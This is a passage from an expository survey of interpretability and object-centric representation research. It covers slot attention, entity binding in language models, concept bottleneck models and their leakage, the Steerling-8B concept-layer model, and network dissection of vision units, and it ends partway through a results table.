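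Suppose an image has three regions, the first two showing a red cube and the third a blue ball. In the first round, slot 1 gets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for these regions, and slot 2 gets the remaining 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the regions' features. Slot 1's average is 94% cube (1.7 out of 1.8), and slot 2's is 75% ball (0.9 out of 1.2). A small recurrent network uses these averages to update the slots. In the next round, each slot should match its own object better, so the division usually becomes sharper. Training uses three rounds.

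Training requires no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture belongs, and the network learns by reducing the difference between the combined picture and the original.

The main test used computer-generated scenes of up to six simple solids. On a scale where random grouping scores 0 and perfect grouping scores 100, the masks scored 98.8. Replacing the attention step with ordinary layers lowered the score to 60.4. An older slot-based method also scored 98.8, but took about seven days to train instead of one. With 11 slots instead of 7, the method still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten objects, more than it had trained on.

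Each slot is a local representation of one object, but the object's properties are distributed across the slot's units. Neither the slots nor their units have names. In a separate experiment, Locatello and colleagues used labels to train the network to predict each object's shape, material, colour, size and position. They used the same classifier for every slot, clearly applying one rule to interchangeable entities, but the names came from the labels. The scenes were still images, so the experiments can't show whether slots stand in causal relations.

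### Slots on natural images

Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. A later method, DINOSAUR, replaced raw pixels as the reconstruction target with features from a network trained on many other images. *QASA* (2026) credits this change with helping slots scale to real images. But in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still criticised slot methods for lacking high-level semantic information and being too sensitive to low-level features. This is a serious problem for Bengio's purposes because a slot that groups regions by colour or texture might hold half a zebra, or a zebra and some of the grass, and people don't have words for most such groupings.

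Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argued that researchers no longer need slots to find objects because segmentation models, which learn from images with the objects already outlined, do it better. They compared the two approaches on artificial scenes with scanned real objects on detailed backgrounds. In scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method scored 29.9 on a measure of how well its masks fit the objects. A segmentation model trained on only 151,000 images scored 63.8, and the much larger Segment Anything model scored 69.7. Of the three, only the slot method had trained on scenes from this collection.

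They then cut out each object, put it on a grey background and passed it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This produces a vector and a possible name for each object. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when the method used the correct answer to choose which cut-out to classify, and to 86.8% with a selection rule that did not need the answer. On another dataset, the same rule gave 88.6% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for whole images.

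The segmentation models had therefore largely solved how to separate objects, but not how to choose which one matters. Bengio's 2017 proposal had left a similar problem open.

Rubinstein and colleagues also question the field's insistence on learning without labels. They point out that even infants don't learn from still images alone, since they can use motion and depth. Their objection seems right if the goal is a working system. But if the goal is to find out whether a network would arrive at people's concepts by itself, outlines drawn around the objects supply part of what it was supposed to find. A network doesn't need built-in slots to separate objects if it has good enough training data. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) studies the representations of objects that form inside segmentation models as they run.

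### Binding identifiers in language models

Text comes divided into words, so a language model doesn't have to find entities among pixels. It still faces the binding problem from the first section, for example when a text mentions a green square and a blue circle.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts. For example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same tag, or binding identifier, to both members of a pair. In symbols, its activations for the kth person and the kth country are

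person: f(name) + b(k)

country: g(country) + c(k)

The tags b(k) and c(k) depend on which pair they mark, but not on the person or country in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

To estimate the difference between the two country tags, they averaged the model's activations for the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first. Anything specific to France or Thailand cancels out. They could then swap the tags by adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's. If the proposal is correct, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris after the swap. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, measured against the original text.

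| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, for both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

These results are unusually clean. Either swap reverses the answers, making both restores them, and random changes have no effect. After a single swap, the model also works out the capital of the swapped-in country, so the change affects later reasoning as it should.

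Tags from one task also work in another. In a task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about people's favourite foods and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own tags. All sufficiently large models in the two families they studied, LLaMA and Pythia, used such tags, and the swaps worked better in larger models.

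Each tag is a direction that does part of the job Bengio intended for keys. It matches one item to another, but it doesn't describe either of them the way "height of the top block" describes a variable.

In a multiple-choice task, however, Feng and Steinhardt found that a model combined each letter directly with its answer instead of giving both a tag. Tags also depend on the transformer keeping a separate vector for each word. If a model added all its activations into one vector, "green square, blue circle" and "green circle, blue square" would give the same total, even with the tags. In that sense, the transformer's separate vectors are built-in slots, and the text determines what goes into them.

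### Retrieval from longer lists

Binding is less regular when there are more pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To learn what information a model uses to find its answer, they built pairs of texts in which different kinds of information lead to different answers.

In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activation from the end of the second question, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the first run. The new answer reveals what the activation contained:

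| Information in the activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" | jam |
| "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| "The word pie" | pie |

A model sometimes needs the last kind because attention can't draw on later words. By the time the model reads "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it has already computed the vector for "Tim" and can't add information about tea to it. To answer "Who loves tea?" later, it first has to fetch a pointer to the word "Tim" and then follow it.

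With only a few pairs, models rely mostly on order. In lists of 20 groups, order still determined a small Gemma model's answers for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. When order led to a wrong item, that item was usually close to the right one. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model confuses two tags that are close together. Models compensate by using the other two kinds of information. A formula that combines all three predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

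All three methods work for any name or food, so the models treat entities as largely interchangeable. But the models look up entities less precisely than a computer program looks up a variable, and they become less reliable as the list grows.

Two studies from 2026 support parts of this account. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* used a different method and also found separate signals for order and word identity, in the queries and keys that attention compares. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined how CodeLlama-13B keeps track of boxes whose contents change. Editing the tag for an object's presence worked better near the beginning and end of the text than in the middle, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found. When the texts included no instructions to move objects, the edit always had the intended effect on the target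 object, but it often disturbed the model's answers about other objects, so the tags are not fully separate variables.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how a model updates its bindings after two boxes swap contents. It covers only one swap and warns that methods treating tags as simple directions may miss part of the mechanism.

### Variables for roles

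A general rule also needs variables for roles, such as "the first item" in "the last item is the same as the first". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied two such rules in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In ABA, the third word repeats the first ("dog lamp dog"), and in ABB it repeats the second ("lamp dog dog"). Llama3-70B was given two complete examples and had to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time, even though the words were random and knowing what usually follows "dog" was no help.

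Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. In early layers, "symbol abstraction" heads compare the last word of an example with the words before it and record the position of the match, mostly leaving out the word itself. This record works like the variable A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction" heads use these variables to predict which one comes next. In later layers, "retrieval" heads find the word that the predicted variable currently stands for.

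To test this causally, they used pairs of prompts like "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog", where the final "dog" plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Copying the output of the first two groups of heads from one prompt to the other moved the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. They measured the shift in the model's preference between the two answers, averaged over 20 prompts, so the result isn't directly comparable with Feng and Steinhardt's accuracies. When they removed the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas they had to remove almost all of the control heads to get the same effect.

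The variables are only approximate, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a language model's reasoning, like a person's, sometimes depends on what it is reasoning about.

### Whether the structure has to be built in

Llama3-70B uses attention and was trained on an enormous amount of text, so experiments on it alone can't show which of the two produced the variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two rules and varied the data and the architecture separately. Webb also worked on the earlier study.

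Their main measure is the flip rate. They averaged a network's activations at the end of the example under each rule, replaced one average with the other, and counted how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. The same two averages had to work for words not used to compute them.

The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was. It rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% when the networks trained on two rules and 95% when they trained on ten. In another experiment, some words always played the role of A during training and others always played B. When this was true of every word, the networks learned which words go where instead of learning the rule. They still answered almost perfectly on data like their training data, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero.

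The architecture mattered much less. Transformers still reached 100% when Li and Webb made their queries, keys and values identical, and about 90% when they replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small network. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Both this network and the transformer also reached 100% on a task that required binding identifiers.

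These results count against the claim that attention is necessary for variables of this kind, and against Goyal and Bengio's view that more data would not be enough without additional built-in assumptions. However, the plain network has no separate vector for each word, so Li and Webb had to make the change across its entire hidden state, at every layer. A successful flip shows that the network represents "the rule is ABB" independently of the words, but not that it has variables A and B that words can fill. Li and Webb say it is an open question how the plain network implements the rule. Even their transformers developed only the first of the three groups of heads from Llama3-70B, and applied the rule to new words in a different way.

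The task also helped the plain network, because its input was always a handful of words in fixed places, with the entities already separated. The network has different weights for each place, so what it learns about the second pair in a list would not automatically apply to a tenth. Slot Attention could go from six objects to ten because all its slots share the same weights. Built-in structure may therefore matter less for learning a rule than for applying it to more entities than appeared together in training.

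## Networks with a layer of named concepts

None of the slots, tags or modules in the last section had names. The surest way to get nameable variables is to choose the names in advance and train the network to use them. Goyal and Bengio had hoped to avoid this, but it is useful in practice because a doctor or a birdwatcher can check which concepts the network has detected and correct them.

### From a photograph to concepts to a species

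Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary image network so that it had exactly one unit per concept. They trained each unit to match labels that people had given, such as "has black wings". The rest of the network sees only these units, so the prediction has two steps:

concepts = g(image)

species = f(concepts)

Suppose the network has to tell crows from red-winged blackbirds using three concepts, and f adds up points for each species:

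crow = 2 × black wings + 2 × thick bill

blackbird = 2 × black wings + 3 × red shoulder

A blackbird sits in the shade, and g gives scores of 0.9 for black wings, 0.4 for a thick bill and 0.2 for a red shoulder. The crow gets 2.6 points and the blackbird 2.4, so the network answers "crow". A birdwatcher who looks at the concept scores can see the mistake and set "red shoulder" to 1. The blackbird then gets 4.8 points, and the answer changes. The bird network of Koh and colleagues also uses a weighted sum for its second step, but with many more concepts and species.

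They compared three ways of training the two steps. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees g's predictions until testing. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In the joint version, both learn together by minimising

species error + λ × concept error

where a small λ lets g bend the concepts if that helps to identify the species.

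The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network grades for arthritis from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Training | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
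| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The named layer did not increase error on the knee X-rays, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. The knee X-rays are probably a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. On the bird photos, the named layer added 2 to 7 percentage points of error.

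The ordinary network has no concept units, so the last figure in its row comes from linear readouts that Koh and colleagues fitted after training. These readouts made almost three times as many mistakes as the named units, which suggests that training for specific concepts helps when they are known in advance.

Named concepts can also make a network rely less on misleading clues. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as wing colour appears against many backgrounds during training, and the background is less useful to g for predicting that concept.

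### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing some of the predicted concepts with the correct values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours at once, and had to correct several groups to make a large difference.

The bird result is somewhat optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The original labels were noisy, so they gave every photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. For example, if most crow photographs were labelled as showing black wings, all of them were given that label. Correcting a concept therefore gives the network some information about the species, which it is supposed to work out itself. They limited the problem by correcting only concepts that were visible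 in the picture.

The independent version gained the most from corrections, though without them it was usually no better than the others. Its second step had learned from true values, so it worked best when given them. By contrast, a joint knee network with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its concepts with the correct ones, so its second step must have been using something in those units other than what their names described.

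### When "has wings" identifies a crow

Researchers call this problem leakage. A small example shows how it can arise even when every concept prediction is correct.

Suppose a network has to separate gulls from crows, and its only concept is "has wings". Both kinds of bird have wings, so a correct yes-or-no answer can't separate them. But the first step, g, outputs a score between 0 and 1. If it gives gulls 0.99 and crows 0.95, both scores correctly round to yes, and the second step can still separate the birds perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.97.

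*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the score ĉ adds to the yes-or-no concept c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. The unit labelled "has wings" actually detects crows, so knowing its score leaves no uncertainty about a bird's species. Knowing only that the bird has wings leaves 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit.

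Joint training encourages the network to encode species in small differences between concept scores. Giving a crow a score of 0.95 for "has wings", instead of the 0.99 it gives a gull, raises the usual concept penalty, −log(score), by about 0.04. With the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds 0.0004 to the total loss. In return, the network avoids a species penalty of 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers. But if a user confirms that a crow has wings by setting its score to 1, the network answers "gull", because 1 is closer to the gull's score.

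*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, in which a score reveals the answer, from leakage between concepts, as when the score for "has wings" also depends on the wings' colour. Both can occur in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) studied the same bird and knee data as Koh and colleagues, using maps of which pixels affected each concept. Their results indicated that graded scores let the second step use information about other concepts and about the task.

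*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler experiment, in which networks had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even with almost no useful concepts. If a network is given only whether a digit is, say, a 3 or a 4, it can classify those two digits correctly but has to guess the other eight, so it should be right about 60% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that graded scores for uninformative concepts gave high accuracy, and that leakage persisted even with empty concepts. These networks learned their concepts before the task, so training did not push the concept scores to encode the answer. The scores still preserve some of the image's structure, which the second step learns to use.

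### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to round the scores, which removes the crow detector in the example because 0.99 and 0.95 both become 1. However, rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concepts. If a leaf hides half of a bird's beak, the network must still output a yes or a no, and the second step gets no information about how uncertain that answer was.

Rounding may not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. For instance, a jointly trained network could learn to wrongly answer "no" to "has wings" for crows. An error rate of 3.1% on 112 concepts already means three or four wrong answers per photograph, so a few mistakes that carry information would be hard to notice.

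Independent training helps because the second step is trained only on true labels, so it can't learn to use the extra information in a score such as 0.95. On the birds, this version's error rate was 4.1 points higher than the joint version's. Some of that gap may come from losing the leaked information, and some may arise because the second step wasn't trained on g's ordinary mistakes.

Other designs give each concept a vector instead of a single unit, which recovers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that these vectors may leak more information than single units do. Making the concept units uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem, because one unit could still encode several concepts, as Mahinpei and colleagues found.

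The trade-off seems unavoidable. If two species differ only in a feature that isn't on the concept list, a network can either confuse them or pass the difference through a unit named for something else. The second option, called leakage, scores better on a benchmark. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly hurt performance. The paper tests for it by training one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones. If the first classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information.

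### Concepts proposed by language models

People had to label the concepts in every bird photograph, which limits bottlenecks to short lists of concepts and small datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues removed the need for these labels in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). A language model lists features useful for recognising each class, such as "a long beak" for a heron. CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, then scores how well each feature fits each image. The concept units learn to reproduce those scores.

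A label-free network doesn't need people to label its concepts, but its labels are less certain to be true because its units learn from another network's graded scores instead of a person's yes or no. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested whether such a network uses the meanings of its concepts. One test scrambles the concepts, which should reduce a network that depends on their meanings to guessing. The other replaces the network's concept predictions with the correct ones, which should not make it less accurate. The label-free network leaked strongly, because its second step read the class from the graded scores.

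Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They built networks that classify texts through named concepts, and others that generate text. ChatGPT supplied the concepts for sets of film reviews, business reviews and news articles, with the news concepts covering categories such as sport and technology. A few topics can't determine the next word of a sentence, so the generating network also has units without names. Sun and colleagues trained these units to carry as little information about the named concepts as possible, because otherwise the network could have generated text without using the named units.

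### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report training it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

To build a list of concepts broad enough for ordinary text, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped these by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. After they added some labels for tone and other attributes, the list had 33,732 entries. A typical entry is "Academic and commercial publishing". A smaller network then labelled the whole training text with these concepts.

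In a blind test, people looked at words that were unusually common in passages about a concept and rated how well names fitted those words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, although it covers only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, people found a clearly recognisable concept in the words 55% of the time and judged the words incoherent 17% of the time.

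The concept layer sits just before the output. Where an ordinary language model would pass on its final list of numbers, h, Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. The model multiplies each concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1, by a vector it has learned for that concept, and k is the sum of the results. The second part, u, is calculated in the same way but uses about 101,000 concepts that the model discovers. The residual ε is whatever remains. In its final form, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token. Each named concept is therefore local in two senses, since it has its own unit for the activation and its own direction for the effect.

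The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is also a sum of three terms. To measure how much of the score passes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of the three terms and calculate the share from k and u. This share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

These figures combine the named concepts with three times as many discovered ones, which had no names when training began, so they set only an upper limit on the named concepts' share. They also ignore whether each contribution is positive or negative, which can mislead. For example, if the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts account for 10/11 of the total size, or 91%, but they cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

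The concept layer in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* doesn't block any information from reaching the output layer, although the company says that its design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The residual ε is defined as the difference between h and the concepts, so adding the three parts together gives back exactly h, and the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer. Only the training pushes information into the concepts, partly by randomly dropping some of the residual.

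Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, without the residual. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, in which guessing gives 25%, its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and they kept the residual. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results can both be true, because a model trained with a residual may come to depend on it very little. With the residual removed, the predictions still depend on the discovered concepts.

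### What the concept layer costs

On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when the model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%. The other models were trained on different data and with more computing power (2 to 16 times as much for the base models), so these gaps don't show how much the concepts lowered the scores.

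Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training small models both with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer slightly changed how fast the models improved with scale, but any penalty from using it did not seem to grow. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling's, so the penalty may be larger in small models. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much better an 8-billion-parameter model would be without the layer.

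Several measures of interpretability also improved with scale. In one, another language model judged whether each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5, although its initial training didn't directly require this match. However, training it to follow instructions raised the measured overlap between named and discovered concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, where zero would mean no linear dependence. Some of what a name describes may therefore be represented in units without that name.

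Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, so its value is right but its name describes only part of what it encodes. To prevent this, they often replaced the predicted concepts with the labels early in training, much as Koh and colleagues did in their independent version. Because the model eventually has to run without labels, they phased out the replacement and had the model use its own graded activations.

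### Does changing a named concept change the behaviour?

If the concepts' names are accurate, strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts by adding each concept's vector to the model's hidden layers, and had another model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the main training, this steering scored 1.07 for presence of the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

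In response, they trained the model to react to such changes, which raised the steering scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. Before this training, changing the variable was not a dependable way to control the model, even though the variable had a name and a fixed place in the computation.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling on medical triage. They gave it 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that kind of hazard. Among the cases written by a doctor, the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47. The best setting of these concepts fixed 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts did not give significantly different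 results, fixing 26 misses and making 29 correct answers wrong.

Surprisingly, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off. If those concepts had represented hazards, switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards. The changes probably just disturbed the model enough to reshuffle its answers.

But Steerling could barely do the task to begin with. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it may have had little knowledge for the concepts to bring out. Basu and colleagues also chose concepts by how their activity differed between caught and missed hazards, not by their names. They describe the concepts as medical, although only about 8% of the list concerns medicine. Their result is evidence against using the concept layer to repair arbitrary mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether a concept such as "academic and commercial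 publishing" matches its name.

The researchers had more success correcting an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a direction they had calculated after training fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. The comparison favours Qwen, because they calculated the direction from the same cases they used to test it. Still, it gives no evidence that building named concepts into the other model made it easier to correct.

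### Relations among the concepts

In all these networks, the concepts affect the answer but not each other. In the original bottleneck, g predicts each concept from the image, and correcting one leaves the others unchanged. If a user adds that a bird has a hooked beak, the predicted probability that the bird has talons doesn't rise. Steerling adds up the concepts' contributions.

Koh and colleagues state that their arrows describe the network, not the world. Swelling, for example, could be a reliable sign of arthritis without causing it. A network could still use "swelling" to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong value would still improve the prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis.

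Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) added dependencies between concepts in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their network predicts a joint bell curve over the concepts' log-odds, including how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose "hooked beak" and "talons" both have expected log-odds of −1, or a probability of 27%, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If a user confirms the beak and raises its log-odds to 2, the expected log-odds of talons rise to −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4, or a probability of 80%. They found that corrections became significantly more effective. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also links the concepts and reports no sign that doing so creates a new route for leakage.

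These links are correlations, which are suited to correcting a mistake but not to predicting the effect of an intervention. For example, attaching a hooked beak to a pigeon would not give it talons. Bengio wanted variables that support both uses.

Dominici and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Causal Concept Graph Models*. They arrange the concepts in a directed graph, and the network computes each concept from its direct causes, so setting one concept changes only the concepts further along the arrows. They report that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones, benefit from corrections to intermediate steps and can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The answers are guaranteed to describe the network's own reasoning, but they are accurate about the world only if the arrows are right. When the arrows have to be learned from labels collected by observation,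 the direction of some usually remains undetermined.

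## Single units that match words in vision networks

People chose the concepts for the networks in the last section and trained particular units to match them. An ordinary image network is trained only on a task, such as sorting photographs into kitchens, airports and other scenes, and its inner units can represent anything that helps. In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues suggested that people have words for the clusters that their brains discovered in the data. If so, some of a network's units might come to match words without being trained to.

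### Finding a word for a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a measurement. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same detector everywhere in an image and so produces a coarse map of its responses. For comparison they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The procedure has four steps:

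1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Enlarge the maps to the size of the images and mark the pixels where the unit is most active, using a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection.
3. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled.
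4. Give the unit the word with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 600 pixels fall in both groups. The unit's score for "lamp" is 600/(1,000 + 2,000 − 600) = 0.25.

The minimum of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked pixels and the lamps cover equal areas, a unit reaches it with only 8% of its marked pixels on lamps. This is still well above chance, since randomly placed marks would score about 0.0025 if both areas were 0.5% of all pixels. But the number of matching units depends a lot on the minimum researchers choose. Bau and colleagues found that other minimums changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

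### Names by layer and by training task

People also judged the units of AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, after it had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Some described the image patches that activated each unit most, and others checked whether the descriptions were right. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, gives the results for each layer. The last column covers only the units that people could name.

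| Layer | Units | Units people could name | Of these, colours and textures | Of these, objects, parts and scenes | Automatic word judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The few remaining units matched materials. In the last layer, people could name about three-quarters of the units, and most of those matched objects.

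*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later applied the automatic method to VGG-16, a deeper network that had learned 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One of these units responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only "airfield" and "hangar", not "airplane", and some airfield and hangar pictures had no airplane. A unit with a low overlap score can still be quite a good detector. This one scored only 0.09, but it could tell airplanes from other objects in a different collection of images with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

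The training task strongly affected how many concepts had matching units, and which ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes had units for more concepts than networks trained to recognise single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images through tasks such as restoring colours that have been removed. These had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. The network that learned to restore colours had almost no colour units, since its input was always grey. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network to write captions, many object units appeared.

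These results suggest that a network forms units for whatever its task requires. They give less support to Bengio's hope that a learner without language would find people's concepts, because the tasks that produced the most object units used scene names or captions.

### The rotation experiment

Almost any direction in a layer might match some word, since there were 1,197 words to choose from and the threshold for a match was low. Earlier research had found that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, much as the rotated code in the first section turned the axes of colour and shape.

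If f(x) is the list of 256 activations for an image x, the rotated list is

r = Q f(x)

where Q is a random rotation in 256 dimensions. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ reverses it. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as the original network.

Bau and colleagues then looked for words that matched the new units and found 80% fewer distinct concepts than before. They also tried partial rotations, and larger rotations reduced the number more. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many of their matches.

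The rotated code was about as useful for recognising scenes. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a network with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original code as their input and to 51.7% with a rotated one.

The words therefore match the individual units, not just the space that the units span. This is impressive evidence for local codes, but the experiment compared units only with random directions. A search over all directions might well find one that matches "lamp" better than any single unit does.

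Training must somehow favour the units' own axes. A likely reason is that these networks apply a nonlinear step to each unit separately, usually replacing negative values with zero, which treats the axes differently from other directions. But the preference is fragile. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matching concepts, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

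### Does a classifier need its nameable units?

A unit can match a word without affecting the network's answer. To measure each unit's effect, Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing larger groups.

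| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (guessing gives 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
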